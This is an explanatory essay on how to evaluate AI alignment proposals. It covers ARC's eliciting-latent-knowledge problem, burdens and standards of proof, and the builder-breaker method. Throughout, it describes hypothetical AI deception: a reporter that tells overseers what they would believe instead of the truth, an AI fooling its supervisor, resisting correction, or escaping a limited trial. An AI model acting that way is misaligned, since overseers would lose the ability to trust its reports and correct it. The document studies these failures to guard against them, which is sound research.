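# How to judge an alignment proposal: standards of proof and worst-case objections

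## Alignment proposals and the example of eliciting latent knowledge

An alignment proposal is a method, usually a way of training, that its authors claim will make an AI system behave as its developers intend. Many proposals target systems more capable than existing ones, so reviewers cannot test them directly. Instead, someone describes a situation, often a strange one, in which the method would produce a system that misleads its operators. The reviewer then has to decide whether that description alone is reason enough to reject the method.

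The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that its human judges cannot check. They considered a series of training strategies and rejected each one because they could describe a case in which it would fail. The blogger Scott Alexander explained their work to a general audience in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) and warned that many of the objections "will seem speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". He added that the ARC researchers admit this but defend the practice, arguing that a far more capable AI would have options people cannot foresee.

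### What a proposal has to state

A proposal such as "train the model to be honest" is too vague to review. In 2021 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that anyone with a proposal should write out a "training story", an account of how training will go and what sort of model it will produce. The first part, the training goal, describes how the desired model works inside as well as what it does, and explains why such a model would be safe and useful. The second part, the training rationale, explains why this training process would produce that model.

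Hubinger's example is an image classifier that recognises cats. The training goal is a network that identifies cats by the visual cues people use. Such a network would be harmless, whereas an agent that valued classifying cats for its own sake might not be, even if both labelled every test picture correctly. Because the story includes a claim about how the network works internally, evidence can count against it, and some does, since image networks turn out to rely on different cues from people.

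The rationale divides again into constraints and nudges. Constraints are conditions that any model the process produces must meet, such as fitting the training data. A great many models usually meet them. Nudges are the reasons to expect training to settle on the desired model rather than another of these, such as its being the simplest. A proposal with a well-chosen goal and accurate constraints can still fail if those reasons are wrong.

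*Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* applies the training-story format to OpenAI's plan at the time for a language model that would do alignment research. The intended model has no goals of its own and is useful only for this narrow work, and the case for its safety rests on that narrowness. A reviewer who sees this written down knows to ask whether a system can do original research and still be narrow and without goals. The format does not fit methods that have no training step, or methods that seek confidence in a model without any account of how the model works.

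A proposal also has to state what resources it requires and how much performance it sacrifices. Hubinger had earlier divided this into two criteria, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*: training competitiveness (whether developers have the resources to train the model this way) and performance competitiveness (whether the resulting model can keep up with rival systems). Christiano and colleagues include similar conditions in their problem. The honest model must take about as much computation to train as the model it replaces, run in about the same time, and do about as well at the original task. They worry that if the unsafe design works best, somebody will deploy it despite the risk, and an uncompetitive safe method would do little to prevent that.

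### The SmartVault

ARC calls its problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, and explains it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The vault's many sensors and actuators are far too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI runs them. The owner can watch the room through a camera.

This AI uses a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People rate samples of predicted footage as good or bad, and the developers train a second model to imitate the ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

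Human raters judge the camera footage, not the room itself. Some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks fine and the raters approve it, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this. The AI becomes good at producing footage that raters approve, whether or not the diamond is still there.

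More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently clever plan might defeat them all and the owner would be permanently competing with their own security system. More data also may not bring more understanding. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser range readings to a human operator. Both have the same readings, but only the drone can interpret them, so it may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of the objects around it.

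ARC would rather ask the predictor. If the predictor correctly expects the camera to show a diamond because a thief is going to tamper with the camera, then something in its computation must keep track of the tampering. That information is the "latent knowledge" ARC wants to elicit. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and leaves disputed cases to human judgment, and it restricts the problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that a robber might use technology no human could follow even with an explanation, and the case would still count, because people understand what it means for the diamond to no longer be in the room.

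To get answers out of the predictor, the developers attach a second output, which ARC calls the reporter. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and it answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers honestly, people can reject every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

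### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's baseline strategy, and the obvious first attempt, is to train the reporter on easy cases, because people's answers to the hard ones would often be wrong. In the easy cases, a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering it tries is blatant. People can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions, so they can label these cases with confidence. Developers hope the reporter will generalise and keep answering honestly when a stronger AI is in charge and people can no longer follow what it does. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible on its face, because the predictor already understands the situation, and putting that understanding into human words may be the most natural way to answer.

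"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls a reporter that did so a direct translator. As an illustration, the paper supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people do the same with different variables. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the points where the predictor has placed the diamond and reports the matching human value, regardless of how the scene looks on camera.

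Training could also produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the actions and footage from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Some notation helps show why the training data cannot separate the two. Here *z* is everything the predictor has worked out about a case, *v* is the part a person would see, and *q* is the question. The human label is *h(q, v)*. Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers fall from the labels.

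- The human simulator computes *h(q, v)*, which is the label itself, so its loss is zero.
- The direct translator computes *t(q, z)*, the predictor's own finding in human terms. The developers picked cases in which people get the answer right, so as long as the predictor is right too, *t(q, z)* equals *h(q, v)* in every one of them, and the loss is again zero.

The two functions come apart only where people would be fooled, and the training set contains no such cases.

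Labelling errors lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If one label in 10,000 is mistaken, the simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches 9,999. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this difficulty aside, partly because they see several ways to reduce such errors and partly because even perfect labels would leave the two reporters tied. The tie would then be settled by the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. They say only that it is "not obvious" which reporter training would find. In Hubinger's terms, the baseline has a clear training goal, but its constraints admit both reporters, and its only nudge towards the translator is the hope that training will naturally produce it.

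The same ambiguity arises outside the vault example. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its developers can mark superstitious answers wrong and accurate ones right, but even if every mark is correct, the marks are consistent with both "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true." *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the two reporters to language models in the same way, and cites experiments suggesting that a model often contains relevant knowledge before its answers reliably express it.

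Friedl and colleagues have since turned the informal argument into a theorem. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates whatever process evaluates its answers. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same reports and no record of sunshine, so they can reward a correct answer about the wind, but no reward can depend directly on whether the sun shone.

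This confirms that the tie isn't specific to the vault story. The theorem rules out certainty but gives no probability, so it doesn't show that the human simulator is the likely outcome. It also doesn't rule out strategies that use evidence other than behaviour, such as evidence from inside the model.

### What it means to accept a proposal

Whether the objection is enough to reject the baseline depends on what a reviewer means by accepting it. The reviewer may mean that it is worth researching, sound on paper, or safe to rely on in deployment.

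The baseline is worth researching, and Christiano and colleagues, who found the flaw in it, agree. They write that researchers have not thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches, which would probably play a part in any practical attempt. A counterexample does little to weaken the case for researching a proposal, and can even help by showing experimenters which failure to measure.

Soundness on paper is a stricter standard. It requires that ARC find no counterexample to a strategy despite trying hard, and the human simulator was an immediate counterexample to the baseline. ARC's later repairs, and a prize contest for outside ideas, were attempts to do better. Even a strategy that met this standard would not be ready for use. ARC describes a solution that appears to work on paper as "ready to start being tested in practice".

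Relying on a particular system for a particular use requires evidence about the model that training actually produced. Developers may set out that evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains that ELK matters here because, if a model's answers need not reflect what it believes, a guarantee about the answers gives no assurance about what the model knows. The paper proposes a predictor designed to be honest but concedes that ELK "is not fully resolved".

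A deployment claim can still be easier to support than a claim of soundness on paper, because it covers much less. Suppose the vault's AI is so weak that its owner can follow every plan it makes. The direct translator and the human simulator then give the same answers, so it hardly matters which one training produced. The objection applies again when the owner installs a stronger AI and keeps the old reporter.

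### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Two reviewers can agree on what they are accepting a proposal for and on every fact about the SmartVault, yet reach different verdicts because they disagree about the burden or the standard of proof. In law, as the publisher Nolo explains, the burden of proof falls on the party who has to prove its case to the judge or jury, and the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. People often use the two terms interchangeably. In alignment, the burden determines whether the proposer must show that a method works or the critic must show that it fails, and the standard determines how strongly they must show it. According to FutureLearn's summary of a 2008 paper by Dare and Kingsbury, burdens in everyday reasoning come in degrees, and whoever has the heavier one must bring more or better evidence than the opponent.

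*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) reports that Prakken and Sartor divide the burden of proof into three kinds. The burden of persuasion stays with one party throughout a trial. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider the matter. An advocate takes on a tactical burden when the argument is going badly and silence would risk losing the point.

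ARC's method fits this division fairly well. The critic has the burden of production and must describe a specific case in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. This gives the proposer a tactical reason to reply, perhaps by arguing that the case is contradictory or that training would find the honest reporter. The burden of persuasion stays with the proposer. After finding the tie, Christiano and colleagues want "an argument that this approach won't fail", and without one they move on. Their standard is also severe. They concede that no real predictor will reason with one tidy Bayes net, but a predictor could work that way, so the strategy "is not allowed to fail" in that case, however unlikely.

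If the critic instead had the burden of persuasion and had to show that the baseline would more likely than not produce a human simulator, the objection would fail, because nobody in 2021 could say which of the two reporters training would produce.

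## Setting the standard: what acceptance permits and what a mistake costs

How strong the evidence for a proposal must be depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A reviewer can approve a proposal that does not work (false acceptance) or turn down one that does (false rejection). For the SmartVault, the owner could lose the diamond after a false acceptance, and a false rejection leaves the owner with a vault that nobody can operate. With the same evidence, a stricter reviewer makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

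### Deriving a threshold

Decision theory compares choices by their expected value, the average of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. Let *q* now stand for the probability that the proposal fails (in the SmartVault notation it was the question put to the reporter). Let *B* be the benefit from accepting a sound proposal and *L* the loss from accepting an unsound one. Suppose for the moment that rejection changes nothing and so is worth zero. Acceptance brings *B* with probability 1 − *q* and costs *L* with probability *q*, so its expected value is

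(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*.

Acceptance is the better choice when this is above zero, which happens when

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a developer wants to deploy a powerful system whose failure would do 999 times as much harm as its success would do good. With *L* = 999*B*, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, so the reviewer should accept only if they are more than 99.9% confident that the system is sound. A research grant is much easier to approve, because if the project fails, the funder loses some money and the researchers lose some time. Together these losses might equal a quarter of the value of a success. With *L* = *B*/4, the threshold is 1/1.25, or 80%, so the funder should support even a project with a 75% chance of failing.

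The same evidence can therefore justify accepting a proposal for one use and rejecting it for another. For example, a reviewer who thinks ARC's baseline strategy is equally likely to produce a direct translator or a human simulator should fund experiments on it but not allow its use to protect anything important.

Accepting a proposal as sound on paper only clears it for testing, so a mistake at this stage does less harm than one in deployment. In *My research methodology* (2021), which describes the approach he and his colleagues later applied to ELK, Christiano expects the practical work that follows to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory. A false acceptance would therefore waste a lot of engineering, but it wouldn't by itself release a dangerous system. If the consequences of a mistake were the only consideration, a reviewer could tolerate a fair chance of failure here.

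Christiano's standard is much higher, and his reasons concern how to do research. For instance, he finds it faster to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that a solution built on pessimistic assumptions also works in easier situations.

A reviewer also has to decide what counts as failure. Christiano counts only failure to be competitive and what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. An AI that sometimes gives poor advice would not be egregiously misaligned. A broader definition would raise *q* but lower the average loss per failure, so a reviewer who changes the definition has to estimate both again.

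### When rejection is also dangerous

Rejecting a proposal may also be unsafe, which the formula so far leaves out. If a reviewer turns a proposal down, developers may deploy something with weaker protection instead. Doctors face this problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *Burden of Proof*, an article comparing legal and medical decisions, says that a threshold for treatment should take into account whether the patient would die without it and whether there are alternatives.

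Suppose the alternative to the proposal brings no benefit and causes the same loss *L* with probability *r*. Rejection is now worth −*rL* instead of zero. Acceptance is better when (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* is greater than −*rL*, which gives

*q* < (*B* + *rL*) / (*B* + *L*).

With *L* = 999*B* and *r* = 5%, this is (1 + 49.95)/1,000, or about 5.1%. A proposal with a 3% chance of failure now passes, though its risk was thirty times the limit when we assumed rejection was safe. Accepting it still has an expected loss of about 29*B*, but that is less than the expected loss of about 50*B* from rejecting it.

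When *L* is very large compared with *B*, the threshold is close to *r*. The benefit then hardly matters, and the reviewer is asking whether the proposal is safer than going without it. If disaster were certain without it, *r* and the threshold would both be 100%, and any chance of success would be worth taking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes close to this position in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that he no longer cares how a method works and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". That is a very low bar for the outcome, but he still wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the system will not kill everyone, and he thinks even this is too difficult.

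### Disputes about the alternative

Critics can object that the second formula is easy to abuse, because the verdict depends heavily on *r*. With *L* = 999*B*, raising *r* from 1% to 20% raises the threshold from about 1.1% to about 20.1%. Nobody can measure *r* from a record of past cases, and the people who know most about the developers' competitors are often the developers seeking approval. A developer could get an unchanged proposal through review by persuading the reviewer that its rivals are reckless.

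The formula also assumes that accepting the proposal removes the danger that *r* measures. In a race between developers this may be false, since a rival may deploy its own system regardless. Suppose the two dangers are independent, either would cause the same loss *L*, and the benefit arrives only if neither strikes. Acceptance then avoids disaster with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), and rejection avoids it with probability 1 − *r*. Acceptance is better when

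(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)(*B* + *L*) > (1 − *r*)*L*.

Dividing both sides by 1 − *r* removes *r*, and the threshold goes back to *B*/(*B* + *L*), or 0.1%. "Somebody worse will do it anyway" is therefore a reason to lower the standard only if deploying the proposed system would stop the worse actor or protect people from them. The argument is also circular when several developers make it about one another, because each one's willingness to deploy is the danger that the others cite. All of them would be safer if none deployed.

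Accepting a proposal can lead to an irreversible disaster, while a developer whose proposal is rejected can resubmit it next year with better evidence. A reviewer who compares only accepting now with rejecting forever therefore overlooks waiting, which is sometimes the best option. Small risks also accumulate. If developers release ten systems, each with an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, every system could pass a risk limit of 5.1%, yet the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

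*r* still matters. If the existing system is dangerous and the proposal would replace it, ignoring *r* leaves people exposed to the greater risk. But anyone who relies on *r* should have to support it with evidence, including evidence that accepting the proposal would reduce *r*.

### How courts set their standards

Courts also have to choose between two kinds of error, and legal scholars have analysed the choice with decision theory since the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this work to papers by John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969. Teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* set out Kaplan's formula. Let *Di* be the harm of convicting an innocent person and *Dg* the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above

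1 / (1 + *Dg*/*Di*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which fits the usual civil standard, "preponderance of the evidence". If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The rule for proposals is the same, with soundness in place of guilt, *B* in place of *Dg* and *L* in place of *Di*.

Kaplan's approach helps explain why courts have several standards. Courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil cases where more is at stake than usual, such as those involving fraud or the loss of citizenship. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a criminal court can acquit without punishing anyone else, but when a civil court refuses to award compensation, the injured person bears the loss. A reviewer who expects developers to deploy something dangerous after a rejection is in the civil court's position,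 because somebody faces a risk either way.

A threshold does not guarantee a particular ratio of errors. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many people take this to mean that jurors should be 91% certain of guilt before convicting. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a 91% threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. The ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent.

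The same thing can happen with alignment proposals. Suppose reviewers judge probabilities accurately and accept only proposals they are at least 91% sure are sound. They see 100 proposals that are each 92% likely to be sound and 900 that are each 1% likely. They accept the 100, of which about 8 fail, and reject the 900, of which about 9 would have worked. That is roughly one false rejection for each false acceptance, even though every decision followed the threshold.

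American courts also fix the standard before a case begins. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which the same article quotes, the Supreme Court said that the parties must know from the start how the court will allocate the risk of error. A regulator could partly resolve the dispute over *r* in the same way, by setting *L* and *r* for a class of systems before any developer applies. The developer could then argue only about *q*.

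Tribe, the best-known early critic of mathematical methods in court, rejected most of this. In *Trial by Mathematics*, he concluded that legal scholars had greatly exaggerated the methods' usefulness, and that the methods would conflict too much with other values to be used generally, even if they made trials more accurate. Kaplan himself saw a difficulty with telling jurors a number, because an instruction to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 99.5% would openly tolerate one mistaken conviction in 200.

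### Engineering targets and the missing record

Aviation regulators do publish such numbers. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, each type of catastrophic system failure should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the record of past aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided that rate equally among them.

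An alignment reviewer cannot repeat this calculation for a system more capable than any that developers have run, because there is no accident record. The reviewer has to estimate *q* by judgment, and two careful reviewers might differ by a factor of a hundred. They would often still reach the same verdict on a grant with a threshold of 80%. But if the threshold for a deployment is 0.1%, one might estimate 0.01% and the other 1%, and so reach opposite verdicts. Tests can rarely settle a disagreement about failures that uncommon, even when the standard specifies a number.

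Some aviation practice is still useful without a record. The same European rules forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Under this rule, the SmartVault's owner would need some protection besides the reporter, in case the reporter turned out to be a human simulator. That protection would have to work even when the footage looked normal, or the same tampering could defeat both.

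The aviation target is also a rate per hour, whereas *q* has to cover everything that the approval permits. Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once. If a million copies each ran for a year with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per hour, the expected number of catastrophes would be about nine. Copies of the same model share its flaws, so they may all fail in the same situation, and using one copy as a backup for another may add little protection.

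When a reviewer cannot estimate *q* well, reducing the possible loss may be easier. Courts usually cannot make liability proportional to the probability that someone is responsible, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, but a reviewer can approve a proposal for limited use. A trial that would bring a tenth of the full benefit and could lose at most 0.9*B* has a threshold of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, compared with 0.1% for full deployment. This only helps if the limits would hold even when the proposal fails, because an AI that could get out of the trial could cause the full loss.

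### A ladder of five standards

Alignment researchers often define a standard by how hard someone must look for failures and what they must find, instead of by a value of *q*. A commenter on *My research methodology* distinguished five such standards:

1. **Naive alignment.** Someone can tell a story about how the proposal works.
2. **Typical-case alignment.** The reviewer tries hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
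3. **Worst-case alignment.** The reviewer tries hard and cannot think of any plausible way it could fail.
4. **Ordinary paranoia.** The reviewer tries hard and cannot think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail.
5. **Security mindset.** The proposal meets the standard of ordinary paranoia, and someone can also write out an argument that it will not fail. Each premise has to be concrete, very likely true and free of value-laden terms.

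The commenter expected many AI laboratories to settle for naive alignment, and expected the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to aim for the typical case. The commenter attributed the worst-case standard to Christiano and, more tentatively, the security mindset to MIRI.

ARC's baseline strategy meets the naive standard because there is a believable story for why the reporter would be honest. Whether it meets the typical-case standard is unclear, since nobody knew which reporter would result from training. It fails the other three standards because training could produce the human simulator instead.

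An argument can fall between two standards. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how developers might avoid a catastrophe, suggests that an AI could learn during its initial training the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and that fairly little further training might then be enough to make it act accordingly. Taken alone, this describes only how things could work. But the essay also considers an AI that learns to fool its supervisor, and argues that even basic audits could make this hard. That brings the argument closer to the typical-case standard, although a reader would still want to know how likely the audits are to succeed.

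The commenter also asked what counts as "plausible", because a loose definition turns the worst-case standard into ordinary paranoia and a strict one turns it into something like typical-case alignment. Christiano replied that he did not see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different. He placed them on a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line between them. Over time, the most plausible failure anyone can describe should become less plausible, until it is obviously not a concern. He saw the security mindset as a stopping point further along the same path, and expected experiments to replace more of the theory as researchers went further. He did not expect a literal proof of safety. He thought that at best there would be convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to describe a plausible failure.

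These standards can lead to different decisions than the threshold formula. Typical-case alignment roughly means that *q* is below 50%, which is the right threshold only if the loss from a mistake is about equal to the benefit of a success. With *L* = 999*B*, a proposal with a 40% chance of failure could meet this standard and still have an expected loss of about 399*B*.

The worst-case standard does not correspond to any value of *q*. A single strange but plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal even if its *q* is far below 0.1%, and a bad proposal may pass because nobody thought of the failure that would rule it out. The standard might also be impossible to meet. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to meet it at 25–50%. If no such strategy exists, requiring one before deployment would mean never deploying, and whether that is wise depends on how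 dangerous it would be to deploy without one.

### Who bears the burden

The threshold largely determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a reviewer puts *q* at 50% before hearing any arguments. A grant with an 80% threshold passes unless a critic gives reasons to raise *q*. A deployment with a 0.1% threshold fails unless the developer gives very good reasons to lower it. The two sides can still disagree about where *q* should start.

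Several people argued about this under Christiano's post. One said that catastrophic misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Another compared AI systems to bridges, saying that most physically possible bridge designs would fall down, but someone who bet that newly finished bridges would stay up "could win money all day", because builders don't choose designs at random. They cited Ben Garfinkel's objection that even if most possible AI designs with large-scale goals would be harmful, it does not follow that developers are likely to build one of them. Someone replied that the comparison relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand, and nobody can do the equivalent for advanced AI. Someone else asked whether bridges collapsed fairly often before builders had thousands of examples to learn from.

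The reply is convincing for systems unlike any that developers have run before, because even good engineers can build a bad bridge if they have never seen one stand. It is less convincing when a developer has long experience with similar systems and proposes a small change.

There are also practical reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They can examine the training data and run experiments on the model, which outsiders often cannot. They also receive much of the benefit, while a serious failure could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. If critics had to predict exactly how a system more capable than any person would go wrong, the most capable systems would be the hardest to object to.

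But a heavy burden of proof on developers can make things worse. They can never fully meet it, because someone can always suggest another possible failure. It may also favour vague proposals, since, as Christiano notes, failures get easier to describe as an algorithm becomes more concrete. And reviewers may apply it to a new safety method while the old one stays in use without ever having passed a review. If the old method has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, demanding 99.9% confidence in its replacement could keep the more dangerous method in use.

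Most of these problems come from applying the burden of proof unevenly or without limit. For deployment, the developer should have to persuade the reviewer that the system is safe enough. The developer should also have to support any claim that rejection would be dangerous, because that claim lowers the standard. A critic should have to describe a specific failure, as ARC's method requires, so that the developer has something to answer. Methods already in use should face the same review as their proposed replacements. For research that poses little danger in itself, the burden should fall on whoever wants to stop it.

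## Looking for failures: the builder and breaker procedure

ARC looks for failures by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case where it would fail. The same person can play both roles. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of an algorithm and telling a story about how it fails.

### The moves

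Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps, which the baseline strategy has already been through:

1. The builder proposes a strategy. The baseline trains the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a description of a world in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
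3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that test case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They may ask for more details and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would find the desired reporter after all.

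If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy, though in practice the builder can often revise the desired reporter first. ARC hopes the game will end with a strategy that nobody can break. It could also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes the researchers doubt that ELK is possible.

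The argument in step 5 can go back and forth. Before ELK, Christiano tested a different method against an imagined AI that made its predictions by simulating atoms. He then realised that such a simulation was impossible, because the computer running it would have to be part of what it simulated. This ruled out the counterexample, but the same problem came back when he replaced the atomic simulation with a model that was merely more detailed than human concepts, or alien to them.

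Most rounds are informal. The builder may start with an idea as loose as "only label the cases we're confident about", and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy based on it. If this is hard, the builder fills in details, which usually makes the breaker's job easier. Either player should be able to be more precise when asked. If a breaker can't make a vague counterexample precise, the researchers take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

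### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer is not enough for the breaker to win. The model has to give a clearly bad answer despite knowing better, which means the breaker must establish three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough, for example, if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that clarifies the words.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, the diamond is gone. If someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years, people could disagree about whether anything was stolen, so the breaker should avoid cases like that.
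- The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Suppose the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, and the reporter says that the real diamond is still there. If the model can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "in the room", all three conditions hold. But if the thief's plan fools the predictor too, the reporter has made an honest mistake, so the breaker hasn't shown that it is dishonest.

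Christiano and colleagues also ignore some failures that are too easy to invent. For example, a reporter might answer correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana" to every question. They expect ordinary regularisation (methods that steer training away from needlessly complicated solutions) to prevent this, so the breaker can't count it as a counterexample.

### Three attempts at better labels

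The baseline's labels all came from people who saw only the video and the list of actions. The builder's next idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets some training questions wrong, while the direct translator gets them right.

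The breaker responds with a better simulator that reasons like a very patient person checking all hundred weaknesses. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must have detected weakness 9, so a reporter with the same abilities should detect it too. The simulator would go wrong only when the operator had fooled the predictor, and then the direct translator would go wrong as well, so the two reporters again perform equally well. Later, a stronger AI might attack the vault using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator would check everything a person could think of, find nothing, and report that the diamond was safe.

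If people don't know enough, the builder can have AI assistants teach them by running experiments, proposing hypotheses and explaining the results. Such assistants might themselves be dangerous, so researchers have suggested training them only on tasks that break down into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works, to see whether ELK would still be a problem. The better-informed operator could then plan and label kinds of tampering that nobody would have understood before, and the patient simulator would get these cases wrong.

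The breaker answers that it may be easier for a machine to learn something than for anyone to explain it. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts the network little by little to reduce its loss, and nobody has to understand the result. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily need much more compute to train. With limited compute, the assistants might teach people only part of what the predictor has learned, and a reporter that simulated these better-informed people would miss any tampering that depended on the rest.

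So the builder proposes that people use gradient descent too. In imitative generalisation, developers search for the change to people's model of the world that would let those people make the best predictions. If the search uses as much computation as training the predictor would, people should end up with a model about as good as the predictor's.

The best model for predicting video might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. The model's variables could also look familiar but refer to different things, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

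The builder can still hope that people would study the model and work out what it means. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules, but perhaps only a few years to find itself in the code. That possibility did not satisfy them, because they wanted a description of how people would recognise the right match in any model the breaker might suggest. Without one, they would still have to choose between reporters that fit the same data.

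### When cost decides the round

The AlphaFold argument defeats the teaching strategy only because ARC requires a solution to be competitive. If developers could use any amount of computation, they could keep training assistants until people understood everything relevant. The requirement rules this out. Ideally, Christiano and colleagues want the extra computation needed for honesty to grow more slowly than the computation needed for the unaligned system.

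The builder could also challenge the breaker's claim about computation by arguing that people doing science could learn anything gradient descent can learn, using about the same amount of computation. If that were true, the counterexample would fail. Christiano and colleagues accepted this as a valid move but did not see how a builder could prove it. Each time the builder asked whether people could learn some feature of the world by doing a particular experiment, the breaker could answer "no", and the builder could not point to a contradiction.

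A record of rejected proposals should state which of Christiano's two grounds for rejection applied, egregious misalignment or failure to be competitive, because an uncompetitive method may still be useful. An honest method that costs ten times as much may suit a hospital or a power grid, or an industry in which every developer has to use it, but a method that produces a deceptive system is unsafe in any of these settings, however cheap it is. Experiments can also measure cost, and Christiano says it would matter a great deal whether an aligned method was 1.01 or 101 times as expensive.

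### Penalising the wrong reporter

Better labels did not separate the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters work internally. The builder can add a penalty to the loss so that, when both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favors the one with the lower penalty.

The simplest penalty is on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, whereas a direct translator only needs to find the relevant concepts in the predictor. However, the human model has a fixed size, and the breaker can make the predictor as large as they like. Once the predictor is large enough, finding the diamond in it takes a longer description than simulating a person.

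A penalty on computation time has a similar but less decisive weakness. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow with the predictor's size, so the breaker has to assume that simulating human reasoning is fairly easy on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of questions might make simulation hard enough for the penalty to favor the translator, and left this open for further research.

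The builder also penalises answers that rely on results the predictor computes late. The predictor may compute that a robber takes the diamond well before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator can answer from the earlier result, while a human simulator needs the predicted footage, so the penalty favours the direct translator.

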